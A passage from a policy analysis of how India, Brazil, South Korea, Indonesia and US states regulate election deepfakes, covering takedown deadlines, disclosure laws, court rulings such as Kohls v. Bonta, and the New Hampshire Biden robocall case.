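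The benefit of removing a post within three hours rather than 36 depends on how quickly it gets its views. The table applies the halving rule for removals to researchers' estimates of post half-life on four platforms.

| Platform (half-life of a post) | Removed 36 hours after posting | Removed 3 hours after posting | Order arrives 12 hours after posting, removal 3 hours later |
|---|---|---|---|
| X (about 80 minutes) | 0% of views prevented | 21% | 0% |
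| Facebook (105 minutes) | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Instagram (20 hours) | 29% | 90% | 59% |
| YouTube (8.8 days) | 89% | 99% | 95% |

On Instagram, the new Indian deadline could prevent most of a fake's views, compared with less than a third under the old one. On YouTube, the old deadline was already adequate. On X and Facebook, neither deadline achieves much unless officials spot the clip almost immediately, because the deadline runs from when the platform receives the order. A fake that many people repost will last longer than these averages, so the estimates of zero are too pessimistic for the clips that matter most. Governments have been shortening the platform's response time, which is the easiest part of the delay to regulate, but hiring people to find fakes in the first hour would probably prevent more views than cutting the platform's deadline from three hours to two.

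Under a binding three-hour deadline, Meta would have blocked the forged Slovak recording of 2023 by about 6 p.m. instead of late in the evening. That would have helped, but copies posted by the former MP Peter Marček had been on Facebook since mid-afternoon.

### Brazil: one ruling, many copies

The other weakness of takedown orders is that they usually name particular web addresses, so they don't cover copies of the same clip at new addresses. When someone uploads the clip again, officials have to find the copy, write another order and wait for the platform to act.

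In October 2022, ten days before the presidential runoff, Brazil's Superior Electoral Court adopted a resolution that set deadlines of one or two hours for removing false claims about the electoral process, with fines of at least 100,000 reais for each hour of delay. Once the full court had condemned a claim, its president could extend the ruling to other posts with identical content. The country's Supreme Court upheld the resolution. Platforms can find exact copies with matching software, so one ruling can cover thousands of posts. This works less well against AI-made variants, because a judge may have to decide whether each one makes the same claim.

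In 2024 Brazil's electoral court added a ban on deepfakes in campaigns. It covers synthetic audio or video that creates or alters the voice or image of a person, living, dead or fictitious, to help or harm a candidate, even if the person agreed to it. A candidate who breaks the rule can lose the right to stand, or the office if already elected. Golkar's video of Suharto would have been illegal in Brazil even though it carried a disclosure notice. A campaign that used AI to dub its own candidate into another language would probably break the rule too. Because the ban ignores consent and disclosure, it is simple to enforce within an hour, but it also prohibits a good deal of harmless campaigning.

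To show that this system reduced misuse in the October 2026 general election, the court would need to publish how many deepfakes it ordered removed, how long each had been online, and how many copies reappeared. Publishing only the number of orders would lead to the same problem as in India.

Judges are more independent than ministers, but Brazil also shows that their orders can be sweeping. On 30 August 2024 Alexandre de Moraes, a Supreme Court judge who had led the electoral court until that June, blocked X nationwide because it had defied orders to suspend accounts and had no legal representative in the country. X complied, and the block ended on 8 October, two days after the first round of local elections. Within days of the block, more than two million people had joined Bluesky, a competing network. The episode is strong evidence that a court can make an unwilling company obey. The block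 also removed a major source of political news, both true and false, for most of the official campaign, and critics objected that the same judge had ordered the suspensions and punished X for refusing to carry them out.

### South Korea's ninety days

Since January 2024, South Korea's Public Official Election Act has prohibited anyone from making or spreading AI-generated audio, images or video for campaign purposes if it is hard to tell from reality. The ban covers the 90 days before a vote, and earlier material of this kind must be labeled. Breaking the ban can bring up to seven years in prison. Election commissions search for material that breaks these rules and tell platforms to delete it.

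South Korea's National Election Commission counted 388 violations of the ban on election deepfakes in the April 2024 parliamentary election and about 10,500 in the June 2025 presidential election. That is 27 times as many, even though the 2025 vote was a snap election called 60 days ahead. AI tools had become better and cheaper, a presidential race draws more attention, and the commission had more practice finding violations. All three would raise the count, so the increase isn't evidence that the ban failed, and the deletions aren't evidence that it worked. The law also doesn't require that a clip deceive anyone, so a realistic video of a candidate dancing counts the same as a forged confession, and the published totals don't separate them.

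A case from the first of those campaigns shows how hard it is to draw the line. In February 2024 a 46-second video circulated in which President Yoon Suk Yeol seemed to confess that his incompetence had ruined the country. Someone had made it without AI by rearranging parts of a real campaign speech, and had titled it an imagined confession. Copies then spread without the title. At the police's request, the Korea Communications Standards Commission, whose chairman Yoon had appointed, held an emergency meeting and ordered providers to block 23 posts.

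Some viewers of the untitled copies were probably deceived, which is a reasonable ground for acting against those copies. The original was political satire, labeled as such at the top. An order requiring the title to stay on screen would have dealt with the deception without removing the satire, but the commission used the takedown power it had.

### Indonesia and the private chats

Indonesia's powers are the broadest of the four. A 2020 ministerial regulation requires online services to register with the government and to remove prohibited material within 24 hours, or four hours in urgent cases, and the ministry can block services that don't comply. In July 2022 it blocked PayPal, Yahoo and the games store Steam for not registering, then restored them after users protested. Prohibited material includes anything that disturbs the public, which can cover nearly any widely shared political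 post.

The 20.6 million items that Meta restricted in Indonesia in the first half of 2026 are very unlikely to have been election fakes, since the country held no national election in that period. Online gambling, the main target of the government's blocking in recent years, is a likelier explanation. The number does show that the takedown system is in daily use and could be used in the next election campaign.

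An ordinary takedown order does almost nothing about media shared in private messages. Officials can tell WhatsApp to remove a public channel or close an account, but copies in private chats remain. A blunter option is to trace the sender. Since 2021, India's IT Rules have required large messaging services to be able to identify the first sender of a message. WhatsApp has fought this requirement in the Delhi High Court, saying compliance would break its encryption. Identifying the sender would allow the government to punish someone, but it would not remove any copies.

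In May 2019, after the presidential election result set off riots in Jakarta, Indonesia's government restricted pictures and video on WhatsApp, Facebook and Instagram for about three days. The restriction probably slowed false rumours about the riots, but it slowed wedding photographs, shop orders and genuine footage of police conduct just as much. Many people got round it with a VPN, which makes a phone appear to be in another country. A government that did this on the eve of a vote would also stop parties and fact-checkers from answering a fake.

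### What officials removed

The Indian cases of 2026 show how a fast removal power works in ordinary use. In May the Chief Justice compared unemployed young people to cockroaches, and students responded by founding the satirical Cockroach Janta Party. Iyer reports that its Instagram page gained 24.8 million followers, more than any established Indian party's. After a protest on 20 July, the account became unavailable in India for a time, and the party's founder blamed the prime minister. The education minister, whose resignation the movement had demanded, left office on 25 July. The removal seems to have achieved little as censorship, but a smaller movement might not have survived it.

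Journalists also received notices. Singh, in *‘Bid to eliminate the messenger’*, describes two against the freelance reporter Sachin Gupta. One was for a post showing a Hindu activist announcing that he would perform a ritual at an Islamic seminary, and the other was for a post showing pilgrims blocking a highway. The police said that the second post promoted violence. Neither notice alleged that the video was false. Singh also names posts by the newspaper The Hindu, two opposition parties and Mohammad Zubair, co-founder of the fact-checking site Alt News. Restricting a fact-checker directly weakens voters' defences, because corrections are among the few remedies that can reach people who see a fake in a private chat.

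Takedown orders also affect satire. In late November the film critic Prashanth Rangaswamy posted a joke on X about a regional party's position on a bill to redraw parliamentary constituencies. Within hours X told him that it had restricted the post at the request of the IT ministry. The Software Freedom Law Centre, an Indian digital rights group, counted 24 blocking orders connected with the bill. Rangaswamy was told who had made the request, but Raman Kumar, who had posted a video about quotas for women, got no reason and found no way to appeal.

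In October, during protests against Chief Election Commissioner Gyanesh Kumar, Delhi Police arrested a man for making a fabricated AI video. By 12 October they had got about 300 posts removed (Waje (2026), in *Delhi Police gets 300 social media posts taken down*). Two days later the total was 500, according to Hindustan Times' *Delhi Police takes down 500 protest-related social media posts* (2026). The police did not publish a list of the removed posts, and the public knows of only one AI video among them. The others may have been copies of it, other falsehoods or angry posts about an election official.

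### The governments' reply

The Indian government says its critics have picked unusual cases. According to its press office, most takedowns in the past two years were aimed at financial fraud, child sexual abuse material and offences against women and children. The Software Freedom Law Centre found that most of the material removed after the youth protests was political. Both claims can be true. For example, a government that removed a million scam adverts and a thousand political posts could accurately say that politics was a tiny part of its work, even if the thousand included most of the posts that embarrassed it. The Centre's count may also overstate the political share, since people whose political posts disappear are more likely than fraudsters to complain publicly.

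Delhi Police gave a narrower defence, saying that several of the posts had come from accounts outside India, including in Pakistan. Indian courts can't reach the operators of foreign influence campaigns, so removal may be the only measure available against them. But the foreign origin of several posts doesn't justify removing the rest of the 500.

Amendments in force since 15 November 2025 also added safeguards, which World Trade Scanner's *India Tightens Content Takedown Rules* lists as authorisation by senior officials, written reasons and periodic review. Police notices must come from an officer of at least the rank of deputy inspector general. Digital India, the government's technology programme, said the amendments were meant to make removals "transparent, proportionate and accountable".

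Gupta's notices came nine months later from inspectors, who are several ranks lower. He says that when he called senior officers in the two districts, they knew nothing about the notices. The inspectors may have been passing on decisions made higher up, but then the senior officers he reached should have known. Outsiders can't tell how common such lapses are. Surya and Usmani report that nobody answered a request under India's freedom of information law about notices sent through Sahyog, and that only one of the Delhi police stations that received questions replied. If officials in the same government carry out the review and nobody else sees the results, it gives little protection against that government.

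Election orders could expire a few days after the vote unless a court renewed them, a safeguard that general orders lack, because a fake about a candidate does most of its harm before the polls close. The person who posted the removed item would be heard while people still remembered the subject. A party in power would also gain much less from suppressing a true story, because the story would reappear with the order attached. None of the four countries sets such an expiry date for its election orders.

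## Disclosure duties and penalties for those who make the content

A takedown order removes a clip, but its maker can post it again. Governments have also written rules for the people who make and pay for political media. Disclosure duties require them to state that an ad uses AI, and bans forbid deceptive fakes for a set period before an election. Violators risk a fine, a prison sentence or a lawsuit from the candidate in the clip. These rules work best against makers who are easy to find, such as a campaign that buys a television ad.

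### The American state laws

According to Gueorguieva and colleagues at the University of Washington, 26 states had laws on political deepfakes at the end of 2025, with Texas and Minnesota banning deceptive AI media near an election and the other 24 allowing it with a disclosure. By October 2026, about 31 states regulated political deepfakes, according to Josephine Walker's *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats* (2026). Congress had set no federal standard, but Representative Shontel Brown proposed one that month that would require a written disclaimer or an "AI" symbol on simulated video or audio of a candidate.

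Penalties vary enormously, as these seven states show.

| State | Rule | Period covered | Maximum or minimum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Ban | 30 days before an election | Up to a year in jail, a $4,000 fine, or both |
| Minnesota | Ban | 90 days before a nominating convention | Up to 90 days in jail, a $1,000 fine, or both; five years for a repeat |
| Mississippi | Disclosure | 90 days before an election | Up to five years in prison, a $10,000 fine, or both |
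| Colorado | Disclosure | 90 days before an election | At least 10% of what the advertiser paid to promote the fake |
| New Mexico | Disclosure | 90 days before an election | Up to $1,000 per violation and $20,000 in total |
| Wisconsin | Disclosure | Any time | Up to $1,000 per violation |
| Indiana | Disclosure | Any time | Damages, if the candidate sues |

Many of the fines are tiny compared with what an ad costs. The 220 AI ads that the Wesleyan Media Project had counted by October 2026 cost about $620,000 each on average. A $1,000 fine would add less than 0.2% to that, and New Mexico's $20,000 cap about 3%. Under Colorado's rule, the same advertiser would owe at least $62,000. A few very large buys pull the average up, though, and a council candidate with $500 to spend might well fear a $1,000 fine. Prison is a more serious threat, but a prosecutor would have to persuade a jury, probably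 long after the election.

### Did candidates in regulated states use less AI?

Gueorguieva and colleagues' study, published in November 2026, is the broadest test of these laws so far. It covers 12,977 candidates who ran for offices from mayor to US senator between 2023 and 2025. The study used Pangram, a commercial detector, to score each passage from their websites, X posts and emails from 0 (no AI help) to 1 (entirely AI-written). It used OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini to classify each image as AI-made or not.

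The detectors flagged 7.6% of 29,996 texts and 6.1% of 104,562 images as AI-made, but the image figure is shaky. The researchers tested the image detector on 340 images, half of which an earlier study had labelled as AI-made. It agreed with the labels on 78.3% of the images, missed AI images in 16.5% of cases and wrongly flagged real ones in 5.2%. Since only half of the test images were real, it flagged about one real image in ten. At that rate, false alarms alone would have exceeded 6.1% of the campaign images. Either the detector made fewer mistakes on campaign images or some of the test labels were wrong, but the test doesn't support the researchers' description of their estimates as a lower bound.

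The growth is easier to believe, because the same detectors processed every year. The researchers scored each candidate from 0 to 1 on how much of the campaign's material appeared to be AI-made. Between 2024 and 2025, the average rose from 0.057 to 0.076 for state house candidates and from 0.055 to 0.089 for state senate candidates. It more than doubled for US House candidates, to 0.135, but the study covers only 12 of them in 2025, all in special elections. Only two states held regular legislative elections in 2025, so part of the rise could come from which candidates were running. Incumbents' scores were about 20% lower than challengers'.

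Hardly anyone disclosed using AI. A text search of thousands of campaign websites found one notice, which read "this website contains content created with artificial intelligence" without saying which content. Neither candidates nor X had added a disclosure to any of the 505 X posts with images that the model had flagged. The true disclosure rate for such posts is therefore very probably below 1%, although some of the images may have been ordinary photographs that needed no notice. In expense reports, only four of the 129 candidates who reported paying for AI tools had paid for one that makes images or audio.

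The researchers estimated the laws' effect by comparing candidates in a state before and after its law took effect with candidates elsewhere in the same years, adjusting for party, incumbency, funding and the partisan lean of the district. Across all offices the difference was −0.018 on the study's transformed scale (95% confidence interval −0.059 to 0.023), so it could easily be zero. Candidates for federal office used modestly less AI under a state law (−0.035, interval −0.064 to −0.005). State candidates showed no clear difference (−0.026, interval −0.076 to 0.024), and neither did mayoral candidates, of whom there were only 144.

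The federal result is weak evidence that the laws restrain anyone. The federal estimate is close to the state one and just has a narrower interval. Even if the laws did nothing, testing three separate groups would produce at least one statistically significant difference about 14% of the time. The researchers also caution that the difference doesn't show that the laws changed anyone's behaviour.

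The overall result also does not show that the laws failed, because nearly all of them cover only deceptive content and the study measured AI content of every kind. If one in fifty AI-made items were deceptive, a law that eliminated all of them would lower the share of AI content from 6.5% to about 6.4%, a change this method could not detect. The study also left out video and audio, where a convincing fake of an opponent is most likely to appear, as well as outside groups and anonymous accounts. It does establish that candidates have not made a general habit of disclosing AI use. They have a reason not to, because in an experiment the researchers cite, voters rated candidates who disclosed AI use as less authentic and less trustworthy.

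### The New Hampshire robocall

One American case over a faked recording reached a verdict. On the morning of 20 January 2024, Steve Kramer, a political consultant, emailed a script to a magician in New Orleans who knew how to use AI tools. A little over an hour later, the magician sent back two recordings in Joe Biden's cloned voice, made with ElevenLabs' software. Kramer's father paid the magician $150. These details come from *In the Matter of Steve Kramer* (2024), an order of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone companies.

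To make the calls appear to come from a New Hampshire number, Kramer searched campaign finance filings and chose the number of a former state party chair who was running a drive to write in Biden's name at the primary. On Sunday evening Voice Broadcasting played the recording to his list of likely Democratic voters, using the equipment of its sister firm, Life Corporation. It had placed 9,581 calls by 7:12 p.m. The first confused voter rang the former chair at about 6:17, so the calls probably took about an hour.

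Investigators traced the calls to Kramer in less than three weeks, although he had told the magician that nobody could trace a call with a false number. An industry group followed the calls back from carrier to carrier to Lingo Telecom, which had put many of them on the network. Lingo named Life, which identified Kramer as the client in its answer to a subpoena on 7 February. The magician went public on 23 February, and Kramer admitted his role three days later. By contrast, the source was unknown in nearly half of the election incidents that the International Panel on the Information Environment collected for 2024.

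| Who | Proceeding | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lingo Telecom | FCC, for vouching for a false number | $1 million penalty and stricter customer checks |
| Steve Kramer | FCC, for falsifying caller ID | $6 million fine |
| Steve Kramer | State prosecution for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate | Acquitted on all charges, June 2025 |
| Steve Kramer | Suit by the League of Women Voters and three voters | $22,500 judgment, November 2025 |
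| Lingo, Life and Voice Broadcasting | The same suit | Settled |

The FCC fined Kramer $6 million for transmitting a false caller ID number with intent to defraud or cause harm, not for the deepfake. He would not have committed that offence if he had used his own number, though other robocall rules might still have applied. The FCC verified 3,000 of the calls, charged $1,000 for each and doubled the total because the conduct was so serious. On 8 February 2024 it confirmed that existing limits on calls with an "artificial" voice cover AI-cloned voices.

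The criminal case, which concerned the calls' message and the election they targeted, ended in acquittal even though Kramer had admitted creating the calls, as New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025) reported. Kramer testified that he had meant to warn the public about AI, and described the calls as "my one good deed this year", according to CBS News' *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*. His lawyers blamed the Democratic National Committee, which had taken away New Hampshire's traditional early place in the calendar. They argued that the primary was only a straw poll because the party had not sanctioned it, and that Biden was not a candidate because his name was not on the ballot. The primary was unusual, and another jury might convict someone who did the same before an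 ordinary election.

The civil judgment was an even weaker test, because Kramer never appeared in court and the judge ruled by default. He says he will pay neither the $22,500 nor the FCC's fine, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The three companies that sold him their services had more to lose. All of them settled with the voters, according to Free Speech For People, which represented the plaintiffs. In August 2024, New Hampshire passed a disclosure law that lets a candidate sue over an undisclosed deepfake.

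### Why phone companies came closer to a chokepoint

American carriers must attach a digital signature to calls on internet-based networks, under a system called STIR/SHAKEN. The signature has three levels:

- **A:** the carrier knows its customer and has verified that the customer may use the number.
- **B:** the carrier knows its customer but hasn't verified the number.
- **C:** the carrier has no relationship with the caller, as with many calls arriving from abroad.

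Lingo signed 3,978 of the New Hampshire calls at level A. According to the FCC's *In the Matter of Lingo Telecom, LLC* (2024), Lingo relied only on a certificate in which Life promised to check its own customers' numbers, and on sixteen years of business with Life, to decide whether Kramer's side could use the calling number. The settlement requires Lingo to check customers against independent records and limits when it may sign calls at level A, according to the law firm Mintz (2024).

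A carrier is a better place to intervene than a social platform for three reasons. Someone who wants to make ten thousand calls needs a carrier to put them on the network, and that carrier has a paying customer under contract, while anyone can open a free account on X in minutes. The signature also stays attached as the call passes between companies, whereas a provenance mark on a video rarely survives an upload. Most importantly, a carrier can check whether a caller may use a number without judging what the caller says. That check would have exposed Kramer's calls without anyone having to recognise a cloned voice or decide whether "save your vote" was a lie.

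Regulators also have more power over phone carriers than over sites like X, which nobody can threaten to disconnect from other websites for hosting a fake. On 6 February 2024 the FCC told all American carriers that they could refuse all of Lingo's traffic if Lingo didn't deal with illegal robocalls within 48 hours. Being cut off like that would put a phone company out of business.

None of this protected the voters Kramer called, since the last call went out more than two weeks before the FCC's warning. In the chokepoint formula, *c* was close to 1 for robocalls, but *d* and *t* were both zero. A correct signature might not have stopped the calls either, because level B marks a number as less trustworthy to other carriers but doesn't block the call. A caller can also easily switch to a more careless carrier or send the recording to WhatsApp groups. Carriers are a chokepoint for mass calls,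 which are a small part of political misuse. The rules work mainly by making it riskier for a company to accept a customer like Kramer again.

### California's two laws

Rules about the content of fakes have done worse in court. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes videos under the name Mr Reagan, posted a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign ad in which a clone of her voice mocked her. Elon Musk shared it, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said such a video should be illegal. On 17 September Newsom signed two bills on deceptive election media, and Kohls sued the same day. The satirical site The Babylon Bee, X and the video platform Rumble also challenged the laws.

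AB 2839, the law aimed at makers, banned knowingly distributing, "with malice", an election communication containing materially deceptive content. It applied for 120 days before an election and, in some cases, 60 days afterwards, according to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*. Satirists could post deepfakes if they labelled them. The companion law, AB 2655, required large platforms to act on deceptive posts about candidates that users reported.

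Judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839 on 2 October 2024 and all of it on 29 August 2025. Because the law restricted political speech according to its content, he applied strict scrutiny, which requires a government to have a compelling reason and to use the least restrictive means. He accepted that protecting elections was a compelling reason, but found in *Kohls v. Bonta* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) that the state could have used less restrictive means. Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025) reported that he saw the law as both censoring speech and, by requiring labels, forcing people to speak. He had pointed out in 2024 that a label as large as the law demanded would fill the screen in a video like Kohls's.

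The judge struck down AB 2655 for a different reason, holding that it is overridden by Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. California appealed in September 2025, and the challengers filed their answer on 11 March 2026, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta*, a page by Kohls's lawyers. The challengers also argue that AB 2655 violates the First Amendment, so the law could still be struck down even if the state wins on Section 230.

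The rulings leave most other state laws standing. A federal trial judge in California can't bind courts elsewhere, and the R Street Institute notes that in most states no one has challenged the more common approach of requiring a disclosure. The institute still opposes these laws and would rather leave it to others to rebut fakes. Mendez's objection to compulsory labels could still apply to any state law that requires a prominent one. The litigation also affects the University of Washington figures, because Gueorguieva and colleagues date California's law from January 2024. Their comparison therefore seems to count Californian candidates as regulated in an election held five weeks after the judge blocked most of the law.

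### The midterm disputes of 2026

A disclosure may be too small for many viewers to notice. The National Republican Senatorial Committee, which campaigns for Republican Senate candidates, released a video in which a lifelike AI-generated version of James Talarico reads aloud from his own years-old social media posts. The words "AI Generated" appeared in tiny capitals in the bottom right corner. According to The American Prospect (2026), many voters might miss the label and believe he had recorded the speech.

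The committee could answer that Talarico did write the posts. The video was still false, because he never read them on camera, and a viewer who missed the label would have taken it for real footage. A label may satisfy a disclosure rule even if nobody reads it. A state can fix that by setting a minimum size, but the larger the required label, the closer the rule comes to the one Mendez rejected.

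Talarico answered with ads of his own. In one, he walks past television sets showing the Republican attacks and denies them one by one. Another, about data centres, carries the notice "Made by humans, not AI" (Shuham, 2026, *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*). Opponents of regulation recommend this kind of counterspeech, but a school board candidate probably can't afford it as a Senate candidate in a closely watched race can.

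Texas's ban did come up in another race in September 2026, when Vikki Goodwin, the Democratic candidate for lieutenant governor, filed a criminal complaint against the incumbent, Dan Patrick. His campaign had run AI ads showing her at a football game in a shirt that read "taxes" instead of "Texas". The ban covers the 30 days before an election, a period that would start on 4 October. Goodwin argued that the 30 days should be counted back from the first day of early voting, which would move the start to 19 September. Patrick's campaign called the video "obvious parody" and later took the ads down. The shirt is fairly good evidence of parody, but the dispute shows a weakness in a 30-day limit, since many Texans vote before election day.

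Representative Derrick Van Orden of Wisconsin posted an AI video in August about his Democratic opponent, Rebecca Cooke. Josephine Walker reports that the fake Cooke says she wants to "take advantage of as much corruption as possible" and give illegal immigrants free healthcare. Cooke never said this. Her lawyers sent Van Orden a cease-and-desist letter on 30 September, and he replied with an AI video of a duck in a Democratic Socialists of America T-shirt yelling "cease and desist".

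Wisconsin was unlikely to penalize the Republican whose ads Cooke challenged. Her own lawyers acknowledged that the state's law "does not apply to federal candidates" and accused him only of violating its spirit, according to Chris Walker (2026), in *Dem Candidate Sends “Cease and Desist” Order to Republican Over Deepfake Ads*. Cooke could still sue for defamation, but a public figure has to prove that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, and a court would be unlikely to decide before the vote. The exemption also makes the University of Washington's federal result harder to interpret. Federal candidates were the only group that used measurably less AI under state laws, but those laws may not cover some of them.

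North Carolina has no law on AI in campaign ads, but a Democratic challenger there sent a state senator a similar letter in August. In all three states the candidates had to do the enforcing themselves, and the only ad taken down was in the state with a criminal penalty.

### Indonesia's rule on a candidate's own image

American laws mostly protect candidates from fakes made by other people, but in January 2025 Indonesia's Constitutional Court limited how candidates may alter their own pictures. Indonesia's election law defines campaigning as persuading voters by presenting a candidate's programme or "self-image". A lawyer had asked the court to clarify "self-image", and the judges ruled that the photographs and images used must be original and recent, without excessive manipulation by AI.

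The court had been more tolerant in 2019, when it rejected a losing candidate's complaint that Evi Apita Maya, who had won a seat in the upper house, had retouched her campaign photograph to look more attractive. By 2025 the judges had seen AI art used throughout a presidential campaign, and they reasoned that a heavily altered image could keep voters from judging a candidate properly.

The ruling avoids two problems with the American laws. Nobody has to search for an anonymous maker, because the candidate is on the ballot, and a campaign can't escape the rule by adding a tiny notice. But the rule's scope depends on what counts as "excessive". It might allow a portrait that smooths a candidate's skin, but it should not allow an AI portrait that makes a 70-year-old look 40. It is less clear whether the rule covers Prabowo Subianto's openly artificial cartoon, because it seems aimed at pictures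 made to look like photographs. The rule does not cover the fake recording of Surya Paloh scolding Anies Baswedan, which was an attack by someone else. Indonesia's next national election is due in 2029, so the rule has not yet been tested in a presidential campaign.
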